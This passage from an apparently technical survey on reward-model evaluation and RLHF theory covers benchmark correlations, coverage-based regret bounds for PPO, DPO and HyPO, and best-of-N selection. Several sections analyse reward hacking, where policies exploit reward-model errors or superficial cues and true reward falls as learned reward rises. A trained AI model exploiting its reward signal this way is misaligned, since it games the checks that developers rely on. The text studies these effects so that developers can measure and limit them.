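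A benchmark can also test a reward model on preferences that depend on information it was never given. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a chosen response, which meets a particular user's wishes, with a rejected one, which avoids them. A language model wrote both. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for general quality, but for meeting the user's wishes they gave the chosen responses about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The best reward model score in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%. The main tests left out the user's profile, so a low score partly reflects missing information, and a reward model that is accurate for the average user could still fail.

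### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

Accuracy predicts results best when the reward model only has to rank responses from a fixed policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from one language model, on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the resulting performance. This is consistent with a proof by Razin and colleagues that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N selection.

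Frick and colleagues tested the link with human votes. Nine reward models each ranked 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, all generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers used DPO to train a copy of that model on each set of rankings, then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where people cast 12,190 votes. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the final ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used each reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average.

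The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from only nine models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and because the researchers had compared many possible predictors. Four of the nine trained policies were rated no higher than the original model. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the final ratings among these high-scoring reward models, so how well a score predicts the ratings depends on which test is used.

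The link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the resulting policy is weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on their evaluation tasks. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similar policies, about as good as a DPO-trained policy that scored 60.3 on the evaluation tasks. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had started from a different model than the policy or had trained on different prompts, produced much worse policies. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

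One explanation, from Razin and colleagues, is that policy gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences between the scores of responses that the policy is likely to write. If those scores are nearly equal, learning is slow even when their order is perfect. They proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance under the initial policy.

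In the three-response example, suppose the reward model scored A at 0.5, B at 0.501 and C at 0. It would rank all three correctly, but the variance of its scores would be only about a fortieth of the true reward's, because A and B make up almost all of the policy's responses. The lower bound on training time would be about 3.4 times as long as with the true reward.

In their experiment, they also made a reward model by flattening the true reward while keeping its order. This model had 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11, but training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures show that accuracy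 can be misleading, but they don't establish that it usually is, because there were only a few reward models and the flattened one lowers the correlation with accuracy.

High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in learned reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, when the true reward can start to fall.

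Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) add in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some mistakes do more harm than others. Giving a mediocre response too low a score can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it. They also prove that errors on very improbable responses have little effect on policy gradient training, but only for a limited time. The maximum starting probability for which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time. In their simplified setting, with an error of size 1, features of length 1 and one unit of training time, the response must start with a probability below about one in a million to keep the change in the policy within 0.01. Accuracy measures that account for the harm of each mistake usually predicted results better, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

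Two reward models can also get the same pairs right for different reasons. Lai and colleagues compared two language models that explain their judgments, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though the reward from RRM-32B kept rising. When the models chose the right response, RRM-32B's explanation failed to match the reference explanation 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. This suggests that RRM-32B relied more on superficial cues, which a policy can exploit. But Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, and a comparison of two models can't establish the cause.

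Judges can rank differently by held-out accuracy than by the quality of the policies they produce, even when training uses only the order of responses. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used online DPO, in which a judge compares new pairs from the current policy throughout training. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on held-out pairs of human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. However, a learned, verdict-only model rated the policies and may have favored those trained with verdict-only judges. A smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

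Researchers disagree about how closely test responses must match the policy's. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that a test's predictive power depends more on the quality ranks of its responses than on which model wrote them, and that using different prompts weakens it. Malik and colleagues found that the reward model's origin and its prompts both had large effects, and Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on other models' responses could be misleading. The safest test uses the deployment prompts and the policy's own responses, and is repeated as training changes the policy.

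### What to report

A report on a held-out test should include:

- **The source of the responses.** It should name the models, the version of the policy and the sampling settings, and give the date of collection if the policy has changed since.
- **The prompt mix.** Readers need the share of each language, subject and type of request, and how the developer separated training prompts from test prompts.
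- **The measure of error.** An accuracy figure should come with the number of labels per pair, the treatment of ties and the rate of agreement between labelers. Calibration or squared error is also needed if the scores will train a policy.
- **The interval.** It should rest on the number of independent prompts or rankings, and allow for any selection among models on the same test.
- **Results by subgroup.** Dividing 2,000 comparisons equally among 20 subgroups leaves 100 in each and an interval of ±14 points. Getting each one to ±3 points takes about 40,000 comparisons in total, so a developer may have to concentrate on the subgroups where mistakes would do the most harm.

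## From an accurate reward model to a good policy

A held-out test measures the reward model's error on responses like those that labelers compared, but a developer usually wants to know how good the trained policy is. Most analyses assume an in-distribution guarantee and derive a bound on the policy's regret from it. The bound multiplies the reward error by a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more likely some responses are under the new policies than under the labeling distribution.

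The steps below follow Song and colleagues, who take $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the labeling distribution. Let $J$ be the true reward $r^\ast$ minus the KL penalty, and let $\pi^\ast$ be the policy that maximizes it. A policy's regret is how far its $J$ falls below that of $\pi^\ast$. Let $\hat J$ be the same objective with the learned reward $\hat r$ in place of $r^\ast$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximizes $\hat J$. The reward model's error on a response is $e(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-r^\ast(x,y)$, which is positive when the learned reward is too high.

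### From regret to reward error

The regret of $\hat\pi$ splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^\ast)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^\ast)-\hat J(\pi^\ast)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^\ast)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$. In the other two the KL penalties cancel, leaving only reward errors. The result is Lemma A.1 of Song and colleagues:

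$$J(\pi^\ast)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[e(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\ast}[e(x,y)]\Big].$$

The regret is therefore small if the reward model overrates the responses of both policies by about the same amount. A shift $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt cancels out, so the weaker guarantee available from comparisons is enough. The lemma also assumes that training finds the exact maximum of $\hat J$. If training falls short by $\eta$, the bound grows by $\eta$.

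The guarantee limits squared errors, so the next step squares the difference. An average is never larger than the square root of the average square, which is a case of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

$$J(\pi^\ast)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y_1\sim\pi^\ast,\;y_2\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\big(e(x,y_2)-e(x,y_1)\big)^2\Big]}.$$

The responses in this average still come from $\pi^\ast$ and $\hat\pi$, and the guarantee covers only responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The last step changes the distribution. Suppose the density ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ never exceeds $C_\pi$. Then the average of any non-negative quantity under $\pi$ is at most $C_\pi$ times its average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Applying this to both responses gives

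$$J(\pi^\ast)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{C_{\pi^\ast}\,C_{\hat\pi}\;\varepsilon'},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the in-distribution bound on the squared error of reward differences. Song and colleagues use a single coefficient $C$ for both policies, which gives $C\sqrt{\varepsilon'}$.

To check the change of distribution on one policy, suppose a policy always returns C in the three-response example. The reference policy returns C once in a thousand attempts, so the density ratio is 1,000. The mean squared error under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.001, so the average error under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{1{,}000\times 0.001}=1$, which is exactly the error on C.

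The full chain of bounds is looser. At $\beta=0.05$, the learned policy returns C about half the time, while the optimal policy almost always returns B. The table gives the bound on regret after each step.

| Step | Limit on regret |
|---|---|
| Actual regret | 0.46 |
| Difference in average reward error (Lemma A.1) | 0.50 |
| After Cauchy-Schwarz | 0.70 |
| After the change of distribution, with each policy's own density ratio | 1.56 |
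| With one coefficient of 1,000 for both policies | 44.7 |

Regret in this example cannot exceed 1.0, so the last two limits are uninformative. Most of the looseness comes from using one coefficient that has to hold for the worst policy.

### Kinds of coverage

Theorists differ over which policies the coefficient must hold for. The values in the table are for $\beta=0.05$.

| Coverage | What it limits | Three-response example |
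|---|---|---|
| Global | Density ratio of every possible policy | 1,000 |
| KL-ball | Density ratio of every policy within a given KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 1,000 for a KL limit of 40 |
| Single-policy | Density ratio of $\pi^\ast$ alone | 2.4 |
| Average (chi-squared) | Mean density ratio over a policy's own responses | 247 for $\hat\pi$, 2.4 for $\pi^\ast$ |

A policy can put all its probability on one response, so if every policy is allowed, the global coefficient is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response. There are about $10^{235}$ possible texts of 50 tokens, so any policy that writes texts of that length gives at least one of them a probability of $10^{-235}$ or less. The global coefficient is then at least $10^{235}$, which is too large for any realistic amount of data to offset.

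Average coverage gives a tighter result because it does not depend on the single largest ratio. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply Cauchy-Schwarz to the density ratio and the error together, which gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

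The quantity under the first root is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. For the learned policy in the example, the right side is $\sqrt{247\times 0.001}$, or 0.497, and the actual average error is 0.496. Replacing 247 with the largest ratio, 496, would give 0.70.

A developer can estimate the mean ratio without labels by sampling from the policy and computing each response's probability under both models. A few rare responses can dominate the mean, so the estimate may be much too low. The KL divergence provides a check because it is the mean of the logarithm of the same ratio, so the mean ratio is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$.

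Density ratios also don't account for what a reward model can infer from similar responses. In Example 6.1, the unlabeled response W has an infinite density ratio, but the useful coefficient is only 10 because of the shared features. The connectivity degree of Pukdee and colleagues is the reciprocal of a coefficient of this kind. Good density-ratio coverage is therefore sufficient for accuracy to transfer, but not always necessary.

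### Reinforcement learning with bounded rewards

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, provided that the learned rewards are bounded. The reference policy is itself a candidate in the maximization and pays no penalty. The trained policy must do at least as well on the learned objective, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r].$$

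If $\hat r$ always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, rearranging gives $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le 2R'/\beta$, which is Lemma 4.1 of Song and colleagues. The same argument with $r^\ast$, bounded by $R$, shows that the optimal policy's KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at most $2R/\beta$. Both policies therefore lie in a KL ball around $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ whose radius is the larger of the two bounds.

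Theorem 4.2 combines this with the chain above. Assume that $\hat r$ has mean squared error at most $\varepsilon$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and that $C_{\text{KL}}$ limits the density ratio of every policy in the ball. Then

$$J(\pi^\ast)-J(\hat\pi)\le O\big(C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

Song and colleagues set the radius at $2R'/\beta$, which is large enough to include the optimal policy if the learned rewards have at least as wide a range as the true rewards.

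The coefficient is finite for any finite radius $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$, but it can be very large. Remark 4.1 in the paper gives a worst case of about $\exp(\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}/\pi(y\mid x))$. Suppose a policy returns some response 10% of the time and the reference policy returns it about once in 220,000 attempts. The density ratio for that response is about 22,000, yet the KL divergence can be as low as 0.9. The researchers therefore have to assume that $C_{\text{KL}}$ is reasonably small.

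A KL ball also contains many policies that reinforcement learning would not produce. At $\beta=1$ in the three-response example, a ball of radius 2 includes a policy that returns C 39% of the time, which gives a coefficient of 386. But the learned policy's density ratio on C is only 1.5. The exact solution for $\hat\pi$ multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)/Z$, so if rewards span a range of 1, no density ratio can exceed $e^{1/\beta}$.

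This lets us calculate how much data the argument requires. The table uses the earlier maximum-likelihood bound with a million reward functions, rewards with a range of 1, a 1% chance of failure, and a target regret of at most 0.1.

| $\beta$ | Largest possible density ratio | Allowed error $\varepsilon'$ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0014 | 700,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.00018 | 5.2 million |
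| 0.2 | 148 | $4.5\times10^{-7}$ | 2.1 billion |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | $2.1\times10^{-11}$ | 46 trillion |

A strong penalty makes the guarantee practical to achieve, but it also keeps the policy close to where it started. The argument guarantees little at the weak penalties that allow large improvements, unless the actual density ratios are far below their worst case.

Coverage of the optimal policy alone would be a much easier condition to meet. Zhan and colleagues proved that this coverage is enough for a method with explicit pessimism, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) gives a guarantee of this type with a chi-squared penalty. Song and colleagues conjecture that it is not enough for ordinary KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

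The three-response example supports them. The optimal policy's density ratio is only 2.4, but the learned policy has a regret of 0.46. If C is instead a one-in-a-million response and $\beta$ is lowered to 0.023, the mean squared error falls to one in a million, yet the learned policy still returns C about half the time and has a regret of about 0.5. Therefore, a bound that depends only on the reward error and the coverage of $\pi^\ast$, and that shrinks to 0 with the error, cannot hold for every $\beta$.

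### DPO under the same guarantee

DPO's policy exactly maximizes the objective for its own implicit reward, so Lemma A.1 applies to it too. If global coverage holds with coefficient $C_{\text{glo}}$ and the implicit reward has mean squared error at most $\varepsilon$, the rest of the chain gives Theorem 4.1:

$$J(\pi^\ast)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\le O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The KL-ball coefficient is never larger than the global one, so the bound for reinforcement learning is always at least as good as the bound for DPO, but not always better. With $R'=1$ in the three-response example, both coefficients are 1,000 whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.29, because the ball then includes the policy that always returns C.

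Proposition 4.1 shows that DPO needs global coverage. If the reference policy gives some response zero probability, then some policy satisfies the accuracy assumption but has $J=-\infty$. The proof uses three responses, one of which the reference policy never produces.

For example, suppose the reference policy returns A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.4 and C never. The true rewards of A and B are still 0.5 and 0.7, with $\beta=0.05$. The optimal policy returns A 2.7% of the time and B 97.3%. A second policy multiplies both of these probabilities by 0.53 and gives the remaining 47% to C. Its implicit reward is too low by 0.032 on both A and B, so the mean squared error under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is only 0.001. But the policy returns C almost half the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite.

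Comparison data constrain the policy even less. The DPO loss for a comparison between A and B depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for them, and multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves that ratio unchanged. A policy that returned C 99% of the time could therefore fit the comparisons between A and B just as well.

The problem comes from where each method applies its penalty. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the current policy and applies the penalty to those samples. DPO's loss includes the reference policy but evaluates probabilities only on the recorded responses. Song and colleagues prove a similar failure for identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss, even when the policy has the lowest possible loss on the labeling distribution.

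The comparison assumes that reward scores are bounded for reinforcement learning but not for DPO. The researchers acknowledge that an unbounded score for C would ruin a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. They justify the difference by pointing out that reward model scores are commonly clipped, while DPO has no equivalent step.

The proposition also shows only that a bad policy can meet the assumption, not that DPO training is likely to find one. A language model normally gives every text nonzero probability, so the KL divergence is finite in practice, but the penalty can still be large. A policy that always returned a text of reference probability $10^{-235}$ would have a KL divergence of 541, which at $\beta=0.05$ subtracts 27 from $J$.

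### Adding samples to DPO

Based on this analysis, Song and colleagues propose a repair called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss and adds a penalty computed on the policy's own responses. Each update computes the DPO loss on a batch of labeled pairs, then samples new responses from the current policy and uses them to penalize that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The new responses need no labels or reward model. An idealized version of HyPO that forbids policies outside the KL ball has the same form of guarantee as reinforcement learning.

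The researchers tested HyPO on the Reddit summarization task with two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. GPT-4 judged the summaries for 600 validation prompts. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
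| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's policy won more often and stayed closer to the reference policy at both model sizes. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where it was 4 points over three runs and each method's standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points. For the larger model, HyPO's policy also stayed closer to the reference policy when training ran for five passes through the data instead of one.

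They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO also used a length penalty in this experiment, so the KL term may not account for the whole difference. Training took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO.

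These results fit the theory's prediction that a penalty on new samples helps, but they are far outside the range in which its bounds are useful. A KL divergence of 49 implies a mean density ratio of at least $e^{49}$, or about $2\times10^{21}$. With a coefficient that large, the regret bound would be meaningless even for an extremely accurate reward model. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on the summarization task. Song and colleagues conclude that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of reinforcement learning, and note that they have not shown KL-ball coverage to be necessary.

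### Other explanations for DPO's disadvantage

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, argues for a different explanation. It starts from the fact that sampling from a policy creates no new human labels, so a reward model learned from existing comparisons can only lose information from them. The paper proves that reinforcement learning and direct maximum likelihood find the same policies if the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class and optimization is exact. With a reference policy, the corresponding result for DPO also requires the policy class to contain the best unrestricted solutions.

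This equivalence holds whatever the coverage of the data. Its apparent conflict with Proposition 4.1 comes from a difference in the reward class. Song and colleagues restrict reinforcement learning to bounded rewards, which exclude the implicit reward of the policy that returns the unseen response, so the two classes are no longer the same.

To test the equivalence, Swamy and colleagues again used Reddit summaries and Pythia models. The reward model and the policy started from the same supervised model and trained on the same comparisons. They used the DPO loss in both arms, so that a difference between DPO and PPO as optimizers could not affect the result. For online DPO, they sampled 25 responses per prompt from the current policy, scored them with the reward model, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. GPT-4o compared the final summaries with human-written ones.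 A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the recorded pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of ordinary DPO brought the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training steps don't explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO hardly changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that redundant samples simply make optimization easier.

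Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but doubt that it is the main cause, because adding a KL penalty to DPO does not close the gap and some methods with no explicit penalty perform well. They also point out that both arms of their experiment used the same regularizer. This last point is weaker than it looks, because online DPO evaluates the policy on its own responses. The same loss therefore restrains the policy on the responses it generates, which is where restraint is needed if the coverage explanation is right.

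They also found that separate reward models predicted held-out, in-distribution preferences better than implicit rewards did, although both used the same data and nearly the same network. Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 assume the same reward error for both methods and differ only in coverage. If the separate reward model is more accurate, reinforcement learning has an advantage even before the distribution changes.

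Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a generation-verification gap: judging a good summary can be simpler than writing one. A language model chooses one token at a time, so its probabilities have to reflect the value of every possible continuation, while a separate reward model only has to score the finished text. If training finds simple reward functions with fewer comparisons, reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches a larger set of policies with the same data.

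They tested this on tasks without such a gap. When the summaries were only two words long, online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by at most about one percentage point. It gave no improvement when the reward was a summary's overlap with a particular human-written one, measured by the ROUGE-L score. That task has no simple judge, because judging requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

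The two-word test does not separate the explanations well, because there are far fewer two-word texts than full summaries, so a data set can cover them much better. The ROUGE-L test is more informative because the responses were of normal length. But a reward model without access to the human summary may also be too inaccurate to help, regardless of coverage. Swamy and colleagues describe their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it.

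*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with DPO when the reward class, the policy class, or both are too limited. If the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class lacks the optimal policy, reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO. If the policy class contains the optimal policy but the reward class lacks the true reward, DPO can still find the optimal policy, while reinforcement learning may fail. If both classes are too limited, neither method is consistently better.

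The same paper finds a statistical difference even when both classes are adequate. Suppose the true reward is linear in $d$ features but only $k$ of them matter. DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$ for $n$ comparisons, while a reward learner that exploits the sparsity can reach about $k\log d/n$. For 4,096 features of which 10 matter, the second figure is about 50 times smaller, ignoring constants. This is a precise example of the idea that a simple reward takes less data to learn than the corresponding policy.

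### Bounds that depend on the loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, bound the result of DPO, IPO and similar methods without using their equivalence to reinforcement learning. Their benchmark $\pi^\ast$ is the policy that minimizes the expected loss on every pair. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, this is the optimal KL-regularized policy. If a policy's expected loss exceeds the benchmark's by at most $\epsilon$, then

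$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\ast\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c_\mu}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c_\mu}}+\frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c_\mu}.$$

Here $c_\mu$ is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the loss rises as a predicted gap moves away from its best value. $R$ bounds the size of the log-probability gaps that enter the loss. $C$ compares the squared reward error under the benchmark policy with that under the labeling distribution, so the labeling distribution needs to cover only the benchmark policy. The proof uses curvature to convert excess loss into reward error, uses $C$ to move from the labeling distribution to the benchmark policy, and then converts reward error into KL divergence.

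Single-policy coverage for DPO is consistent with Proposition 4.1 because the theorem also makes the strong assumption that every policy in the class gives every response a log-probability between $-R/4$ and $R/4$. No response can then have zero probability, which rules out the counterexample. With $10^{235}$ possible texts, $R$ would have to be at least 2,164, and the factor $e^R$ would be far larger than the global coefficient it replaces.

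The bound is more useful for comparing losses. DPO's logistic loss flattens as the gap grows, so its curvature falls exponentially with $R$, whereas IPO's squared loss has constant curvature. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Reddit summaries with each loss, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the trained models' summaries with the original model's. The DPO policy improved until about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the IPO policy improved at a similar rate and remained stable.

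At the end of training, the average gap in log-probability was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, and the estimated curvatures were 0.00066 and 2.0, respectively. Using the average gap for $R$ makes $e^R$ about $6\times10^{31}$ for DPO and 108 for IPO. The average gap is smaller than the largest gap, so neither figure gives a true guarantee, but they rank the two methods in the same order as the experiment. The squared loss has an advantage here, but its matching preference model makes choice probabilities linear in the reward difference, which the researchers consider less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

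### From measured reward to true reward

Tang and colleagues instead bound the gap between a trained policy's true objective and the estimate a developer can measure, which is the policy's average learned reward minus an estimate of its KL penalty. Their bound doesn't involve an optimal policy, so it applies even if training stopped early or found a poor solution.

It also allows for a common shortcut in the KL estimate. Developers compute the penalty from the log-ratio $\ell(x,y)=\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ of sampled responses, and often clip it to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ so that a few extreme samples don't dominate. For $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between the measured and true objectives is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

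$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)(1+2\beta\tau)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+C_{\chi}\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big].$$

The first term is sampling error. In the second term, $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution and $C_\chi$ is the square root of the mean density ratio. The last term is the average amount that clipping removes, where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with 0.

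If we treat the draws in the three-response example as independent prompts with the same three possible responses, we can compute both error terms for the learned policy at $\beta=0.05$. With 10,000 prompts, four responses each, $\tau=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the sampling term is 0.044. The reward term is 0.497, and clipping removes nothing. The developer would measure an objective of about 0.69, while the true value is 0.19. More evaluation prompts would shrink only the sampling term, so the developer would become more confident in an estimate that is about 0.5 too high.

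Tang and colleagues also split the coverage coefficient into a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. If a subject makes up 1% of the labeled prompts and 10% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is 1.35. The response factor is the largest value over all labeled prompts, so a large change in the policy on one kind of prompt can determine it. The same theory applies when a developer chooses a policy after seeing the evaluation. Picking the best of 100 saved versions raises the sampling term in the example from 0.044 to 0.066 and can favor a version with a larger reward error.

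A per-prompt shift in reward cancels from the regret bound but directly changes the measured objective, so the developer must first fix the zero point for each prompt. New comparisons can then tighten the bound. More labels from the old distribution can lower $\varepsilon$, and labels on responses closer to the current policy's can lower $C_\chi$.

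## Choosing the best of several sampled responses

Best-of-N selection returns one of $N$ responses sampled from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it returns any given response at most $N$ times as often as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. Because this bound on the density ratio depends only on $N$, the consequences of an in-distribution guarantee are easier to work out for best-of-N than for a trained policy.

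In the three-response example, C has the highest learned reward and wins whenever it is drawn. Otherwise B wins if it is drawn, and A wins only if all $N$ draws are A.

| $N$ | Probability of returning C | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.89 | 0.26 |

The average true reward is highest at $N = 10$. Up to that point, extra draws mostly replace A with B. Beyond it, A is rarely selected, and extra draws mostly replace B with C.

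Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Their main theorem is that the average true reward changes direction at most once as $N$ grows. The theorem holds if the true reward rises with the learned reward up to some point and then falls, as it does from A to B to C.

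The theorem as stated covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose there were also a one-in-a-million response D, with a learned reward of 1.1 and a true reward of 1. The average true reward would reach 0.69 at $N = 10$, fall to about 0.01 at $N = 10{,}000$ and approach 1 at $N = 10$ million. A developer who finds one peak therefore can't rule out a second. Finding even the first peak requires some information about true rewards, because the learned reward keeps rising as $N$ grows.

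### A limit for every selection method

Huang and colleagues ask how well any selection method could do on a fixed prompt if it can draw unlimited responses and observe each one's learned reward and probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on that prompt under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Regret is the average true reward lost compared with some policy $\pi^\ast$, with no KL penalty. $C$ is the average coverage coefficient of $\pi^\ast$, which is the mean of $\pi^\ast/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses drawn from $\pi^\ast$.

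Their Proposition 2.3 states that, for every method and any achievable $C$ of at least 16, there is a case with coverage at most $C$ in which the regret is at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

A version of the earlier two-reward argument gives a bound of this form. Suppose the reward model scores every response at 0.5, which is exactly right except on a set $S$ that has probability 1% under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$, the true reward on $S$ could be 0.82 or 0.18, since either means an error of about 0.316 on 1% of responses. In the first case the best policy returns only responses from $S$, which gives a coverage of 100, and in the second it avoids $S$. The scores and probabilities available to the selection method are the same in both cases, so its expected reward must be at least 0.158 below the best policy's in one of them. Drawing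 more responses doesn't help, because they don't reveal the true reward.

### The two costs of best-of-N

For best-of-N itself, Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues bounds the regret, up to a constant factor, by

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $N$ must be at least of order $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$.

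The second term is the loss from overoptimization. Since no density ratio exceeds $N$, the change-of-distribution step from the previous section limits the average error on the returned responses to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$.

The first term accounts for drawing too few responses. The proof compares best-of-N with a hypothetical selector that approximates $\pi^\ast$ by rejection sampling. The selector accepts each of the same $N$ draws with a probability proportional to its density ratio under $\pi^\ast$, up to a cap. With enough draws, the distribution of the selector's output is close to $\pi^\ast$. Best-of-N takes the top-scoring response from the same draws, so its learned reward is at least as high as the selector's.

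The two terms balance when $N$ is about $(R_{\max}C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of order

$$\big(R_{\max}\,C\,\varepsilon^2\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)\big)^{1/3}.$$

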